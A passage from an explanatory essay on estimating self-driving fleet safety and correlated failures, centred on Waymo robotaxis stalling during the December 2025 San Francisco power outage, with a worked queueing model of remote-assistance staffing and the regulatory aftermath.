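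Driving conditions may also change after testing. If rain makes up 1% of the test drives but 10% of future ones, an analyst can count each rainy drive ten times, as Li and colleagues do for tasks that are rarer in testing than in use. But no weighting can correct for a condition that never occurred in testing. Li and colleagues also point out that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, analysts could learn nothing about the future from past tests. A major software update is a less extreme change, but it can create kinds of failure that no earlier test could have found. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions that a system has met too few times, which could help designers decide when the system should decline to act.

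### Many miles but few disasters

The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three measure how often something happens, not how much harm it does. Suppose a fleet drives 500 million miles a year. Ordinary crashes kill one person a year, and once every 20 years, on average, a fault that affects every car at once kills 100 people. The long-run average is six deaths a year, slightly more than the 5.5 that human drivers would cause. But there is a 78% chance that no such disaster happens in the first five years. In that case, the five-year record would probably show about five deaths in 2.5 billion miles, and the fleet would look more than five times as safe as human drivers.

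Conservative Bayesian inference would not correct this if it counted miles as independent trials. Each mile is a fairly separate test of whether a car can avoid a cyclist, but for a fault that affects every car at once, all the miles driven on one day are closer to a single test. By the rule of three, showing that such a failure happens less than once in 20 years would take 60 years without one, however large the fleet. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that successive runs of a program are independent by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. That helps with failures that come in clusters, but only after a cluster has appeared in the record.

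An assessor with too few independent trials can still limit the damage by releasing the cars in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe such a scheme, in which a company starts with little exposure and expands as safe driving tightens the cautious prediction. A shared fault can do less harm in a small fleet than in a large one, but a small fleet is also less likely to expose problems that arise only when there are many cars.

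### A dark Saturday in San Francisco

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area that day.

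The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and sometimes request confirmation from a person at a remote centre that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The times below come mainly from Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and the text messages from Mass Transit (2026).

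| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals fail, and the cars have no notable problems |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation surge, and replies slow down |
| 5:46 PM | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
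| 8:24 PM | The chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 PM, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.)

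Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one uncertain car on a normal day. Like automatic load shedding in Spain, it did harm in a situation its designers had not planned for. The safe stop that can justify high prior confidence in a car's safety also blocked the streets. A delayed ambulance does not count as a crash, so a fleet could cause many such delays without changing its death rate per mile.

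### Staffing for independent requests

Waymo has declined to say how many remote staff it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, on average, and a reply takes one minute. That makes 200 requests an hour, enough to keep 3.3 people busy. If the cars ask independently, the hourly number of requests has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. Eight people on duty would then seem more than enough, since only one request in 43 would have to wait, for an average of 13 seconds.

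Now the signals fail, and each car sends a request once every 40 minutes of driving. That is 1,200 requests an hour, 71 standard deviations above the average, while eight people can answer only 480. The queue grows by about 12 cars a minute at first, then more slowly because waiting cars don't reach any more dark signals.

| Time since the signals failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that now joins the queue |
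|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 13 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 250 | 31 minutes |
| 1 hour | 370 | 46 minutes |
| Eventually | 470 | 59 minutes |

Doubling the staff to 16 would still leave about 140 cars waiting. Keeping the queue short would take more than 20 people, over six times as many as the average workload requires. Reducing how often the cars request help would be cheaper. If each car sent one request every two hours, the fleet would send 400 an hour, and the original eight staff could answer them all.

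The independence assumption also becomes more tempting as a fleet grows, because independent requests vary less relative to their average. One standard deviation is 7% of the average with 800 cars and only about 2% with 8,000, so an operator who plans for independent requests will keep fewer spare staff per car in a large fleet. But a power cut multiplies every car's requests, so the extra staff needed grow in proportion to the fleet. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

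In the real queue, unlike in the example, some stopped cars blocked others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. He also speculates that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which would make delays grow even faster than a staff shortage alone would explain.

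The hotline the city used to report blocked streets failed at the same time. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent long periods on hold. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests. The hotline was meant to help when a car got stuck, but an event that strands hundreds of cars will also overload the hotline.

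### Repairs and demands

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

Marking the blackout is probably the most useful change, because it removes many of the requests instead of answering them faster. It also means a person checks fewer crossings while traffic is unusual. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage with fewer checks, but many of those crossings included a human check, and all took place in one outage.

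Some critics wanted more than a fix for power cuts. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he calls on regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Smith would require a car waiting for help to keep moving safely or reach a position of minimal risk, and wants emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed staff.

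An earthquake could be much harder for the cars to handle than the December power cut. During the power cut, they could still contact the remote centre, though slowly. If an earthquake knocked out the mobile networks as well as the power, the cars might get no answers at all, and adding staff would not help.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials said that removing stuck cars was not the job of firefighters and police, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much. The representatives would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have enough staff to reply faster. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

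State regulators had begun inquiries before the hearing. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting standards for remote drivers. In January the CPUC, which was already revising its rules for driverless taxis, asked Waymo and others about the stoppages. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that those rules needed to address. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), filed comments in February. On 17 November 2026, state regulators barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

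Other shared causes stopped the cars that year. In July 2026, some ran out of charge while idling in holiday traffic, then blocked streets for hours, as Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. On 18 November, several could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

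An alert for dark traffic signals would not have detected either problem. An alert that counted stopped cars, whatever the cause, could have worked in all three cases if Waymo had a safe place to send the cars and enough people to move the ones that could no longer drive.
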